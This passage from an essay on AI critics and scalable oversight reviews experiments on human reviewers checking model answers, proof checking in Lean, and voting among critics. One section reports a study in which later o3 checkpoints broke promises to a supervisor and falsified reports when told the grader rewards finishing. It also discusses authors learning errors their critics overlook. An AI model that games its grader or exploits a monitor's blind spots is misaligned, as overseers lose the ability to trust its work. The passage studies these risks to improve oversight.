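The reanalysis doesn't prove this, because people may talk longer about questions they find hard. On questions about a long text, the number of messages made no difference.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, with questions on law, medicine and Lojban that few participants could answer unaided. Each question had two options, and participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. In the first experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. Half first read the model's arguments for both options. In the second, 106 paid freelancers each read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and checked each one online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of questions to research,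 written by GPT-4.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People without the model | 55% (their first guess) | 73% (ten people who did online research) |
| People who consulted the model | 69% | 74% |
| People who also had extra help | 73% (arguments for both options) | 73% (research questions) |
| The model alone | 75% | 75% |

Anyone in either experiment could have reached 75% by always accepting the model's answer, and no group averaged higher than that.

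The first experiment shows how this happened. The model's original answer was wrong on one question per person, or 192 in all, but people still reached the right answer on 72 of them (38%). The overall results imply that people ended up wrong or undecided in about 18% of the cases where the model was right. By the earlier formula, when a quarter of the answers are wrong, a reviewer who catches 38% of the errors lowers overall accuracy if their false alarm rate exceeds about 12.5%. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model produced arguments for the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people noticed contradictions in the model's messages or pieced the answer together from information in them.

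When the model was wrong, people who had read the arguments for both options were more accurate than those who hadn't. This is encouraging for debate, although the researchers hadn't planned the comparison in advance, and the effect was too small to produce a significant gain overall.

In the second experiment, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. The same happened in a later group offered $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that when people confirmed any claim in the model's answer, they took that as support for its conclusion. In the Lojban example, someone who verifies that the model translated "at the funeral" correctly learns almost nothing about which of two words means "cry", because both options begin with the same phrase.

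Bias may not be the only cause, because on hard questions a non-expert can also find misleading evidence online. People did move further towards the model's right answers than towards its wrong ones. The extra help was also poor, since experts thought only about 40% of the suggested research questions would be useful, and none was a direct objection to the answer. A critic that names a specific mistake may help people more, as CriticGPT seemed to help people reviewing code.

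The ten people who worked without AI did about as well on average as the others, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the model's answers. The researchers didn't assign people to this group at random, so these scores are only weak evidence that seeing an answer first can hold back the best reviewers.

### Training against the critic

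Developers can reward an AI author each time a critic approves its work, whereas nobody rewards a surgeon each time a nurse approves a plan. As already mentioned, the AI may then learn to make errors the critic can't see. Human authors also learn to please their reviewers, for example by adding a doubtful analysis to satisfy a referee, but a model in training gets far more practice.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether such training makes a model more responsive to what its grader rewards. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a capabilities training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented articles, memos and other documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained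 another copy on documents that swapped the two preferences.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and had to choose between keeping the promise and finishing a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
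| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later. The later version of the model was also much more sensitive to that preference in a second test, where it could falsify reports. On harmless questions of coding style, later versions followed the grader's supposed preference more on average, though the trend was weak or unclear in some tests.

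This has limited bearing on weak critics. The grader in the documents had a clear preference that the model had learned about, whereas a weak critic is meant to favour right answers but sometimes fails to recognise them. Højmark and colleagues didn't test whether later versions would exploit a critic's oversights. Their evidence also comes from a single training run, and developers normally add safety training before they release a model.

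Still, a model that pursues its grader's approval has a reason to learn which errors the grader overlooks, and a strong author may be good at predicting a weak critic's mistakes. The critic's detection rate could therefore be much lower after the author is trained than developers measured beforehand. They would need to measure it again on the trained author's errors, using a better check to identify them.

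When the late version believed the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise less often than the early version did. Training that makes a model more responsive to its grader can therefore improve its behaviour if the grader rewards the right thing, at least while the model believes its work is being graded.

### Proof checkers

In mathematics, a program with no expertise can already check work by an author of any ability. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. Its core accepts a step only if the step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms, the definitions and what the proof has already established, so the author's confidence doesn't affect the result. An error that a human referee could find only by comparing distant pages appears in Lean as a single step that doesn't follow. In effect, the program turns integrative errors in the reasoning into procedural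 ones.

Lean rejects some correct arguments, because mathematicians routinely skip steps that their readers can fill in. The only harm is the time the author spends adding the missing step.

Lean can verify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Suppose an AI model proves that a fast algorithm exists for a famously hard problem. The formal statement has to define what an algorithm is and how to count its running time. If the definition counted arithmetic on numbers of any length as one step, an algorithm could do an enormous amount of work in a few steps, and Lean would accept a valid proof about a computer that nobody could build.

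So someone who knows the field must still read the definitions and the final statement, though this is far less work than checking the whole proof.

Few of the decisions that nurses, referees and junior developers check have a formal definition of correctness. No one can write down in Lean what makes an operation suitable for a particular patient. Software is an intermediate case, because developers can prove that a program meets a precise specification. But if the specification omits currency units, a program that returns cents to a module that takes euros could still pass.

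### Running many critics

AI critics cost far less than human reviewers such as the second nurses in Sydney. Chen's reported experiments on up to 67 models cost about $270 in total. Developers can afford to have many critics read every piece of work, so how they combine the objections matters most.

False alarms add up with AI critics as they do with human reviewers. o3-mini's false alarm rate on Python programs was 3.5%. If ten critics each had that rate and their false alarms were independent, 30% of sound programs would draw an objection from at least one of them.

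Requiring a majority can work much better. If three critics each catch half of the errors and object to 3% of sound decisions, and their mistakes are independent, at least two of them will object to half of the errors but only 0.26% of the sound decisions. An expert who errs 5% of the time and follows every majority objection would then be wrong about 2.8% of the time, compared with the 5.35% calculated earlier for a single critic.

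But this calculation is right only if the critics' false alarms are independent. Suppose instead that the false alarms all concern the 6% of sound decisions that look odd, such as a high dose of morphine for a patient who is used to it, and that each critic objects to half of these. A majority then objects to 3% of all sound decisions, the same share as a single critic.

Experiments on voting suggest that shared errors limit the benefit of combining models. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Chen likewise found that combining models rarely beat the best one on tasks with checkable answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues more hopefully that agreement between independently trained models can identify right answers better than a model trained to score reasoning steps, but it also treats how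 much the models' errors differ as decisive.

Critics may have an advantage over voters, though, because an objection can include a reason that someone can test. For 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer. Some of those answers were presumably lucky guesses, and nobody can tell from the votes which model to believe. In programming, however, a single critic can supply an input that makes the program fail, and the programmer can confirm the error by running the program on that input, even if the other 14 critics approved the code.
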